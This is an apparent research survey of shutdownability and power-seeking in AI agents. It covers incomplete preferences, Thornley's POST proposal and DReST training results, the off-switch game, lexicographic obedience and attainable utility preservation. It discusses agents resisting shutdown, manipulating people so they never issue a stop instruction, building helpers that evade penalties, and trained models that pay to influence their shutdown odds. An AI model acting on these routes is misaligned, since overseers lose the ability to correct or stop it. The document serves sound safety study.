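If the situations aren't equally likely, a random draw can balance the deal. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.6. Without a deal, the average score is (0.6, 0.4). If u1 always gave up its veto, C would become more likely and u1's average score would fall. Suppose instead that u2 always gives up its veto, but a draw at the outset removes u1's with a probability of two thirds. Then C keeps its original probability of 0.4, and the average score rises to (0.62, 0.42).

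An agent that has made the simple deal ranks B with the bonus above C, and C above plain B. A single utility function could produce the same ranking. For example, with a weight of 0.49 on u1, the three outcomes score 0.54, 0.51 and 0.49. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either with some third option, a suitable deal may be available. They therefore expect the agent to keep making commitments until it behaves as if it had one utility function. Their argument is intuitive, and they leave a rigorous version to others.

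Another reason to take the idea seriously is that an agent's usual motive for keeping its final goals unchanged, which Bostrom described, gives it little reason to preserve a gap in its preferences. If the executor comes to prefer B to C, she will choose B over C in future, and by her present values no other option in that choice is better than B. She therefore has no strong reason to resist the change, though she may have no reason to seek it either.

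### Rules that avoid exploitation

Thornley argues that an agent can avoid these losses without complete preferences. He proposes that it should never choose an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an executor in the first pump who has given up equal shares with the money for division by need then refuses to switch to equal shares without the money. Her refusal doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't rank division by need below equal shares without the money.

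Thornley argues that his policy protects an agent from every money pump aimed at gaps in its preferences. He also proves that the policy never requires the agent to choose something it ranks lower. This proof holds only if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. He says that if the agent doesn't know what is coming, we can blame a loss on its ignorance instead of its preferences.

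The policy makes the agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) discusses the same feature in a theory by Edward McClennen, whose resolute agents choose a plan at the start and keep to it. The main worry there is whether people are psychologically able to do this. This might be easier for a machine with a reliable record of past offers.

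To avoid missing a gain, the agent has to look ahead, since remembering past offers doesn't help. Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument considers only an agent that judges each trade separately and lets any function veto it. An agent that compares whole sequences of trades will already reject a sequence if another scores at least as high under every function and higher under some. In the example with two equally likely situations, it would reject the policy of never swapping. If it can't see the better sequence, it won't know that it has lost anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. But a designer or a training process could detect the loss and change its preferences.

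In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen turns this reply into a set of proofs. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat earlier. The agent's preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better.

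Petersen then tests the rule on agents that plan in different ways. If an agent keeps choosing whichever plan now looks acceptable, the rule makes it invulnerable when nothing is uncertain, and also under uncertainty if its later plans don't affect the probabilities of earlier events. If the agent works backwards from its own predicted choices, the rule makes it invulnerable even without that last condition. He needs the refinement because an ordinary version of maximality doesn't guarantee this for agents that work backwards. So the executor loses in the first pump because of how she uses her preferences, not merely because they have gaps.

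Invulnerability doesn't prevent every kind of loss. In the original fork, the rule permits stopping, going on to B and going on to C. An executor may go on without having picked an outcome, and then choose B or C arbitrarily. Neither ranks below the compromise, so the rule allows this, although stopping would have given her a higher expected score under both functions. Gains of this kind make commitment attractive, and here the agent would get one by committing to Stop.

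### Whether the gaps survive

Even if incomplete preferences are safe from exploitation, an agent might gradually start to behave as if they were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. It can happen when the agent discovers options it hadn't thought of. For example, the executor turns down equal shares with the money in favour of division by need, and only then learns that she could swap to equal shares without the money. She must refuse the swap to avoid a sure loss, although she still ranks neither option above the other. Someone who saw only this choice might think she preferred division by need.

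Petersen proves that in decisions without chance events, trammelling doesn't occur if no new outcomes appear. If new ones appear, the agent still chooses arbitrarily among the available outcomes that nothing else beats and that it can't compare with each other. He also derives a general limit on trammelling by sorting outcomes into classes, where the agent can compare two outcomes exactly when they belong to the same class. The agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

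The second result depends on the strong assumption that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. An admissible set will often violate this assumption. For example, wasting the whole estate may be worse than both B and C under every function, so the executor can compare it with each of them, but she still can't compare B with C. The result about outcomes that nothing else beats doesn't need this assumption, so it is more useful here.

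Wentworth's objection, in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that Petersen's rule moves the completion to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The example with two situations illustrates this. The rule leaves three policies:

| Policy | Average score | Weight on u1 that would make it best |
|---|---|---|
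| Make only the first swap | (0, 1) | Below 0.475 |
| Make both swaps | (0.525, 0.525) | Between 0.475 and 0.5 |
| Make only the second swap | (1.025, 0.025) | Above 0.5 |

Whichever policy the agent adopts, some single function would have told it to do the same.

Petersen answers that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from a set of options today might pick C from the same set tomorrow, which an agent that preferred B would not do. He and Wentworth seem to be answering different questions. Petersen asks which options the agent finds acceptable before it chooses, because that matters for a proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. Wentworth asks whether the agent will spend resources to protect the plan it picked. Wentworth's question is more pressing for the risk from a single powerful system, since an agent that picked B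 arbitrarily and keeps to it may defend it as effectively as one that always wanted B.

### What completion would mean for power-seeking

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the agent in the argument about open values ends up acting on one function. The power-seeking theorems then apply to it directly, because they describe agents that maximise a single reward function. The difficulty about later choices also disappears, because the agent values the junction with the same function it uses to choose there. It can make better use of resources too, because it has settled what to use them for.

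But the theorems are about most functions in an orbit, and completion doesn't select a function at random. With a weight of 0.49 on u1, the completed agent ranks the original compromise first, so it stops. So a deal that gives the two functions roughly equal weight produces an agent that prefers the compromise, while a lopsided deal, or a random choice between u1 and u2, produces one that wants to keep going.

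If Thornley and Petersen are right, an agent can keep its gaps without being exploited, and it need not become a maximiser of one function. That removes one argument for expecting power-seeking but doesn't show that the agent will be restrained. Maximality and Petersen's rule both permit going on in the original fork, and they require it when the compromise scores 0.4 and a planned coin toss scores 0.5. An agent with gaps will also take resources whenever doing so improves its whole plan under every function.

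Training may remove the gaps in an agent's preferences before the agent makes any choices. Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a single reward function to their replies. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people usually can't reply that two answers are incomparable. Someone forced to pick may choose differently the next time she sees the same pair, and they prove that she will then look irrational to the system learning from her. If people picked B half the time and C half the time, the fitted function would probably give the two nearly equal scores. Incomparable options would then be treated as tied, so a small amount of extra money could decide between them.

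## Designs that use open values to restrain an agent

Training could also create gaps in an agent's preferences that no amount of money would close, which Thornley proposes as a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. A second design keeps the agent unsure what people value, so that it has a reason to let them stop it. A third penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals.

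### Why a tie about shutdown is fragile

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, roughly one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Suppose designers want an agent that doesn't care when people shut it down. If its preferences are complete, it must rank a short trajectory and a long one as exactly equal. But if the long trajectory then gains one paperclip that the agent values, the agent will prefer the long trajectory and may resist shutdown. If the short trajectory improves instead, the agent may try to get itself shut down. Thornley (2025) calls this a knife edge in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Designers can't avoid this problem by making every long trajectory tie with the same short one, because all the long trajectories would then tie with each other, and the agent would have no reason to do its job well.

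Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it never has a preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

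An admissible set can represent these preferences if it is large enough. One such set starts with a function that scores how well the agent does its job, and includes every function made by adding a bonus or penalty that depends only on trajectory length. These functions all rank trajectories of the same length in the same order. For any two trajectories of different lengths, some function ranks the longer one higher and another ranks the shorter one higher. In the fork example, by contrast, a bonus of more than 1 was enough to put B above C.

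### From the gap to neutrality

An agent that picks at random between a short life and a long one might also pick at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world chooses between gambles. It never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, so resisting only changes the chances. In his example, the agent cares about nothing but paperclips:

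| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Suppose that resisting shutdown uses up one of an agent's paperclips, whether shutdown then comes early or late. An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists anyway, to gain time to make more. Thornley wants an agent that is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to change the probability of an early or late shutdown. A neutral agent would therefore keep the paperclip and allow shutdown.

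POST doesn't imply neutrality on its own. Thornley first extends the preferential gap from trajectories to gambles, using three further conditions that include negative dominance. He then adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several prizes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. Suppose an ice cream shop lets you pick a flavour or spin a wheel on Monday, and offers only the wheel on Tuesday. If you were happy to spin the wheel on Monday, it would be strange to bribe the seller to bias it on Tuesday.

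This condition resembles the stronger version of premise 5, on which a shared gain in resources settles a choice between options that the functions otherwise rank differently. Here the functions rank trajectory lengths differently, but resisting has a drawback on all of them, and that settles the choice. Requiring the functions to agree about whole gambles would not settle it, because a function with a large bonus for long trajectories ranks resisting higher. An agent that followed maximality could therefore resist or not.

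The fork example shows how much the condition adds. Suppose a fair coin will decide between B and C, and the executor can spend 0.05 to raise the chance of B to 90 per cent. Doing so raises her expected score from 0.5 to 0.85 under u1 and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05 under u2. The functions rank the options differently, but Thornley's condition forbids the spending. A rule that uses resources to decide such cases can therefore restrain an agent, provided that resistance uses up resources instead of bringing them in.

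Thornley thinks resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could have put toward its goals. He discusses two exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that was the best site, but having several separate ways to shut it down would make such an accident unlikely to matter. An agent might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips if it resists and survives. Allowing shutdown is then no longer better for every length of time the agent might run, so neutrality doesn't determine whether it resists. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

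### What a neutral agent still does

Many useful actions are better at some lengths and worse at others. An investment, for example, is wasted if shutdown comes first. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for these cases, on which the agent chooses the option X with the highest value of

Σ u_l(X)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, and u_l(X) is the expected utility of X given that length. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Suppose one option earns the user $1 immediately, and another earns nothing at first but $3 later if the agent is still running. Counting dollars equally at both lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It acts as if it were certain that nothing it did could affect when it would be shut down.

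Neutrality removes only one motive for seeking power, and it gives the agent no reason to avoid gathering resources. If the agent's job is to make money, more money is better however long the agent runs, and the agent can plan for years ahead.

Neutrality can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or get $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if it avoids early shutdown. Stealing leads to early shutdown 99 per cent of the time, and working only 1 per cent. Working therefore has an expected return of $100 and stealing only $3. But stealing pays a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. This works for mistakes that people notice and whose harm they can tolerate.

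### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training often rewards one best action, which the agent then always takes. To train random choice, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward called DReST, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent goes through a series of runs that look identical to it, and can't remember which lengths it chose before. Its reward in run i is

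(c/m) × λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

Here c is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, n is the number of earlier runs in which it chose that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If an agent does two runs with perfect scores, choosing between two lengths each time, and λ = 0.9, the first run gives a reward of 1. The second gives about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.05 if it switches, so an agent that always picks the same length gets a total of about 1.95. Since the agent can't remember its first choice, it does best by choosing each length with probability 0.5, which averages 2.00 in total.

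After tests on simple gridworlds, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. An update of 7 October 2026, *Towards shutdownable agents*, replaces the language-model results because the order of the options in the prompts had partly caused the earlier results.

The gridworld agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown, which lengthens the episode. The experiments measure how randomly an agent chooses between lengths by entropy, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available score that the agent gets, given the length it chose. In gridworlds the agents had not seen before, those trained with an ordinary reward had an entropy of 0, and DReST agents had 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm.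 DReST agents were also more useful, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The update suggests that choosing randomly kept DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

A typical training prompt for the language models offers four options: shutdown after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or shutdown after 100,000 timesteps with an analysis scoring 9 or 7. The model should pick at random between the options scoring 5 and 9 and avoid the other two. All four models learned to do this fairly well on new kinds of task, and their usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

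A harder test measured whether random choice leads to neutrality. In one prompt, a model has a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of late shutdown, with a score of 9. It can write a script that makes late shutdown 75 per cent likely but lowers both scores by 2. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, but a neutral model would not write it. The table gives the average results for models trained with an ordinary reward and with DReST. The last column covers a follow-up test in which accepting lower scores to change the odds raised the expected score only slightly.

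| Model | Entropy, ordinary → DReST | Answers that pay to influence shutdown | The same, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

DReST moved every model in the right direction, and noisier answers don't seem to explain the change. Noise would push the rates towards 50 per cent, but two models fell below 50 per cent on the follow-up test. And DReST models still influenced shutdown in 95 to 100 per cent of answers when doing so raised the score at one or more lengths and lowered it at none.

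A neutral model would never pay to change the odds, however, and on the main test all four models paid about two thirds of the time or more. The strongest evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, which chose between lengths almost exactly as POST requires but paid to change the odds in three answers out of four. It scored 0.88 on entropy, where a model choosing each length with equal probability would score about 0.90 because the experiment samples only eight answers per prompt. This is evidence against expecting competent models to meet the ice cream condition, at least for small models facing an unfamiliar kind of question.

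*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* anticipates this gap. It argues that choosing at random is the wrong way to define having no preference, and that what matters for shutdown is whether an agent will give up one thing to gain the other. The training rewards random choice directly and relies on an unwillingness to make such trades following from it. Training on gambles as well might close the gap, and Thornley proposes the same method for them, but in these experiments gambles were used only for testing.

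### Whether the design is needed and what it costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as this work assumes. Thornley had earlier proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that respects people will also mind ignoring the request, apart from any consequences. So an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks.

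That reply assumes the agent cares somewhat about what people want. POST is meant as a safeguard for agents whose other preferences have gone wrong, including ones that care only about paperclips. The disagreement is therefore about how likely such agents are, and Thorstad thinks an agent that obeys imperfectly is still far from being indifferent to a catastrophe.

Thorstad also argues that POST carries a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In one gridworld, an agent has two timesteps, or five if it presses the delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many more coins it could collect by doing so, so adding coins can make its loss arbitrarily large. Its usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because the score compares the agent's policy only with others of the same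 length. Thorstad likens the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

Thornley's point about gambles answers part of this. An agent that is never sure how long its life will be follows the summing rule and need not choose at random between a short life and a long one. But the comparison with the tax-dodger still holds, since the agent that steals $2 reasons in just this way. The update acknowledges that its measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense and leaves a test of ordinary usefulness to future work.

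### An agent that is unsure what people want

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the agent's goal fixed but makes the agent uncertain about it. As Benavoli and colleagues describe it, a robot's sole goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows the action or switches the robot off.

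Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[U] to the robot. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action exactly when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which has the same form as the value of information in the earlier section on open options. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm.

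Suppose the mother is still alive, and the executor proposes to divide the estate equally now. The executor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 1 to the mother and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −1. The expected value is 0.2 if she acts at once and 0.6 if she asks first. If the mother gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 0.6 − e, so it is still better when e is below 0.4. In general, if the executor thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, she should defer when e is less than 1 − p, which means that the mother must be less likely to be wrong than the executor is.

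Benavoli and colleagues recast the game so that the robot learns from the preferences a person reports. They prove that the robot stays under human supervision if the person is rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility, which a system that produces a single best guess does not do.

The main objection is that the agent has less reason to defer as it learns more. When p reaches 0.99, the executor gains only 0.01 by asking a mother who never errs, so she will act alone if the delay loses her 0.02. If the mother errs 2 per cent of the time, the executor will act alone even without a delay. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned all it can from people may still be uncertain about what is good, but if it can already predict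 whether they will press the switch, it learns nothing by letting them press it.

A defender can answer that an agent which knows what people want no longer needs supervision, which is true if its starting assumptions included the right answer. Otherwise, it may become confident in a wrong answer, and it will then treat attempts to stop it as mistakes. Sven Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring will teach it people's actual preferences.

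### When the person has no answer to give

The game also assumes that the person knows U. Suppose instead that the mother's values are indeterminate, and that equal division is worth 1 under one admissible function and −1 under the other. If somebody insists on an answer, she allows it half the time:

| Executor's choice | Score under u1 | Score under u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −1 |
| Ask the mother | 0.5 | −0.5 |
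| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

None of these three options is better than another under both functions, so maximality permits the executor to act without asking. If she averages the functions equally, all three tie, and any small drawback to asking makes it worse than the other two. Only a cautious rule such as maximin selects a single option, which is to do nothing.

An executor who wrongly believes there is a fact to learn does no better. She takes the mother's changing answers for mistakes, as in the forced choices described earlier, so e is 0.5. She then never gains by deferring, because 1 − p is at most 0.5. Letting the mother report that the options are incomparable, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend, would prevent this error but wouldn't give the executor a fact to wait for. The executor could still defer because the decision belongs to the mother, but that reason depends on authority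 rather than information.

### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues suggest a different way to make an agent obey an instruction to stop. If a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, her total utility is the sum of one part for shutdown and one for the task. A fixed value for shutting down then can't make an agent stop when she says stop and continue when she says continue, so the value has to depend on the instruction.

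Even then, an agent that adds up utilities can trade obedience for success at its task. If the penalty for evading shutdown is 100, the agent evades whenever doing so adds more than 100 to its task utility. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexicographic utilities. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and compares them by task performance only if they tie, so no amount of success can outweigh disobedience. Preferences like these are complete, but they violate the continuity axiom behind ordinary expected utility, so a single number per outcome cannot represent them.

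Strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in disobedience and another has a 0.09 per cent chance, the agent must take the second even if it achieves nothing else. Strict priority may also leave a loophole if the first comparison concerns only what the agent does after an instruction. Talking the person out of giving the instruction would then count as perfect obedience, and the task gives the agent a reason to try. A designer would have to include such manipulation in the first comparison. Benavoli and colleagues say that even the simple dependence on instructions is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

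### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Turner's dissertation develops a method that acts on power more directly, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which may even be random. In one version, the agent then maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the reward for the agent's main task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve, as measured by Rᵢ, after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent loses reward for changing how well it could pursue the auxiliary functions, but it doesn't pursue them.

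Take u1 and u2 as the auxiliary functions, and suppose that an executor who does nothing today will get the outcome she aims for 60 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with the lawyer. She could hire the lawyer, or she could sign one of two agreements that are available only today:

| Action today | Attainable under u1 | Attainable under u2 | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
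| Do nothing | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Hire the lawyer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Sign the compromise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Sign for equal shares | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The vertical bars in the formula make gains count as much as losses. A penalty on losses alone would discourage the executor from signing anything, but it wouldn't discourage her from hiring the lawyer. With gains counted too and λ = 1, she hires the lawyer only if that adds more than 0.14 to her main reward. When every auxiliary function changes in the same direction, the formula in effect penalizes the change in POWER, with the auxiliary functions as the distribution. When they change in opposite directions, as with equal shares, the penalty is larger than the change in the average, because a gain under one function doesn't cancel a loss under another.

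The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If the agent would be switched off unless it intervened, doing nothing leaves it able to achieve very little under any auxiliary function. Disabling the switch raises what it can achieve under all of them, so the penalty is large. Turner found that AUP produced cautious behaviour in small gridworlds, including one with an off-switch that the agent could disable. In larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, agents completed their tasks with fewer side effects even when the penalty used a single random auxiliary function.

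These environments contain no other agents that could work on the main agent's behalf, and the researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that such helpers could defeat the penalty. An agent might build a powerful helper that pursues the main task but leaves the agent's own abilities as they would have been otherwise. The penalty applies to a helper that takes the agent's orders, because the agent could use it for other goals, but it may not apply to one that follows a fixed plan. The October update's team concedes in a comment that POST has a related weakness, since an agent would create helpers if they were useful enough at every length. The team adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them.

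### What the designs assume and whose options they protect

The three designs require different things of the admissible set. The off-switch game requires that one member be correct and that a person can identify it, so it fails when human values are indeterminate in the way premise 1 describes. AUP doesn't require a correct member, and its auxiliary functions needn't be acceptable versions of human values. POST makes the members disagree about trajectory length, even though human values don't contain this disagreement. People may well care whether a useful machine keeps running, but the designer makes the agent ignore this so that it won't resist shutdown.

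POST may not restrain an agent whose other values are open too. Neutrality applies only if allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting at every length. Suppose resistance also changes how the executor divides the estate, so that at each length resisting leads to B and allowing shutdown leads to C. Then resisting is better at every length according to u1 but worse according to u2, so neutrality doesn't determine what the agent should do. Thornley's summing rule doesn't help, because it assumes complete preferences among gambles of the same length.

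AUP differs most sharply from premise 5, which says the agent should take any step that would leave it better placed by the standards of every admissible function. AUP penalises such steps. That is useful if the step is copying itself to another server, but AUP would also penalise the executor for recovering a forgotten debt, which would be right on both readings of the will. A small λ keeps the penalty from deterring harmless gains, but it also weakens the penalty on dangerous ones.

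POST and the off-switch game both protect people's choice of whether to stop the agent, but little else. A neutral executor lets the daughters dismiss her but may have sold the house before they do. AUP covers a much wider range of options, but they are the agent's own, so it protects people's options only when the two change together. If the executor can't use the daughters' private letters for any auxiliary goal, burning them doesn't affect her ability to achieve those goals, so the penalty is zero.

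## What is known about trained systems

These designs specify how an agent with certain preferences would act, but developers can't install preferences directly. They train a system, which may learn something other than what they intended and may pursue it badly. The theorems about optimal policies don't cover such systems, so it matters whether the tendency to keep options open depends on optimality.

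### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* shows that it doesn't. What matters is whether changing a procedure's settings readily changes the outcome it picks. Let θ stand for the settings, which might be a utility function, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in the set X. Call the outcomes available after stopping S and those available after going on G. The procedure is retargetable from S to G if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

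p(S | θ) > p(G | θ) implies p(G | φ·θ) > p(S | φ·θ)

The same rearrangement turns every setting that favours stopping into one that favours going on. By the pairing used in the earlier theorems, settings that favour stopping therefore can't outnumber the others in any orbit. In the version with n permutations, described earlier, each orbit has at least n times as many settings that favour going on as settings that favour stopping.

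The settings needn't be a utility function. One of the paper's examples has a dial with six positions, where position 1 selects the smaller set of outcomes and the other five select the larger. Swapping position 1 with any other retargets the procedure. A procedure that picks the smaller set whatever its settings can't be retargeted.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for several familiar ways of choosing. The table shows some of them applied to the fork example, for all six ways of assigning the scores 1, 0.6 and 0 to the outcomes A, B and C.

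| How the agent picks an outcome | Go on is likelier | Stop is likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the lowest score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Draws twice at random and keeps the better | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among scores of at least 0.5 (satisficing) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks with probability proportional to e^score (Boltzmann choice) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
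| Always takes A | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Even an agent that aims for the worst outcome usually goes on, because the worst outcome is usually B or C. The Boltzmann agent is so noisy on this scale that it goes on 51 per cent of the time even when A is best, because going on leads to two of the three outcomes. Only the last agent, which ignores the scores, lacks this tendency.

All these agents choose among outcomes, not single moves. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to driving to a random destination versus turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that picks each move at random stops half the time in the fork.

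The definition also covers some agents with an admissible set, such as one that uses maximin. The whole set is treated as this agent's setting, so a permutation swaps outcomes in both functions at once. In the original set, A scores 0.6 under both functions, while B and C each score 0 under one of them, so the agent picks A and stops. Rearranging the outcomes can put the safe 0.6 on A, B or C, and the agent picks whichever outcome has it, so it goes on under two of the three sets. The tendency therefore extends to agents with open values, but it doesn't determine what this agent does under its actual set.

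### What the settings control

The earlier example of keys and swords came from Montezuma's Revenge, which also shows that the direction of the tendency depends on what the settings reward. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If the settings reward the first move itself, at least four times as many of them favour one of the other moves as favour going down. Turner and Tadepalli show that this also holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries the moves and estimates their rewards.

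If the player will die unless it goes down, most settings that reward moves lead to its death. But most settings that reward the screen the player sees much later favour going down, since a living player can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, and less useful, than retargetability over final outcomes.

After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because it can visit other rooms and collect different items. Suppose an agent could find and reach whichever possible screen has the highest reward. If leaving makes n times as many screens available as staying, at least n times as many reward functions in each orbit would lead the agent to leave as to stay.

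As with DQN, poor exploration limits how far an algorithm can be redirected. Suppose the reward is 1 for the starting position and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the reward is instead 1 for completing the game and 0 for everything else, the algorithm has to learn the whole game from a single distant reward, which most algorithms of 2022 couldn't do. Go-Explore, which explores much better, could probably be redirected in more ways. Turner and Tadepalli thought the reinforcement learning agents of the time posed no danger of staying switched on against their designers' wishes, but only because they couldn't learn such complex behaviour.

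### Rewards and learned goals

The argument from retargetability to power-seeking agents assumes that different rewards would give an agent different goals. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli warn that they use "reward function" loosely, and cite an essay in which Turner argued that a trained network may not be best understood as optimising its reward. Training uses the reward to adjust the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This doesn't ensure that the network represents the reward or tries to get more of it, especially in unfamiliar situations.

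Turner later pointed to a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network tended to send the mouse to that corner and sometimes to the cheese. Turner thinks this behaviour is easier to predict by asking what training reinforced, although someone could write down a reward function that fits it after the fact.

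Resource-taking can arise in the same way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then cut the forest down when it was put in new environments. Such an agent takes resources out of habit, without working out that they would be useful.

This is a problem for premise 1 as well as for the theorems. A designer's intending an agent to have a particular admissible set does not guarantee that training will produce it. For example, a designer might reward a system according to u1 in half its training episodes and u2 in the other half. The system might learn to act on both functions, or it might learn only to sign whatever document appears first.

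### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns a goal, and ask which goals its training leaves open. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. Its behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

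States that the agent never visited had no effect on its training, so swapping their rewards in any training-compatible reward function gives another training-compatible function. The set of these functions therefore has the closure under permutation that an admissible set lacks, but only for unvisited states.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new state where one action is certain to shut it down. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent can't get back to any state from its training. Consider another new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Let V be the expected number of visits to it, with later visits counting for less. If shutting down is optimal, then

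r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(other state)

where r is the reward for one visit. If the agent cares enough about the future, V is greater than 1, so shutdown must have the higher reward unless both are zero. Swapping the two rewards then makes returning to the other state better than shutting down. If there are n such states, there are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one or the other lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90 per cent.

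The proof gives the agent the shutdown reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model the agent keeps receiving a terminal state's reward. This makes a large difference in the fork, where v1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.8. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes on and then stays in B receives the equivalent of nine visits' reward. If A's reward is given only once, stopping is therefore worth 1 and going on is worth 7.2. A single reward might suit a robot whose rewards end when it is switched off, but it fits the executor less well, because the daughters would live with a compromise long after she had finished her work.

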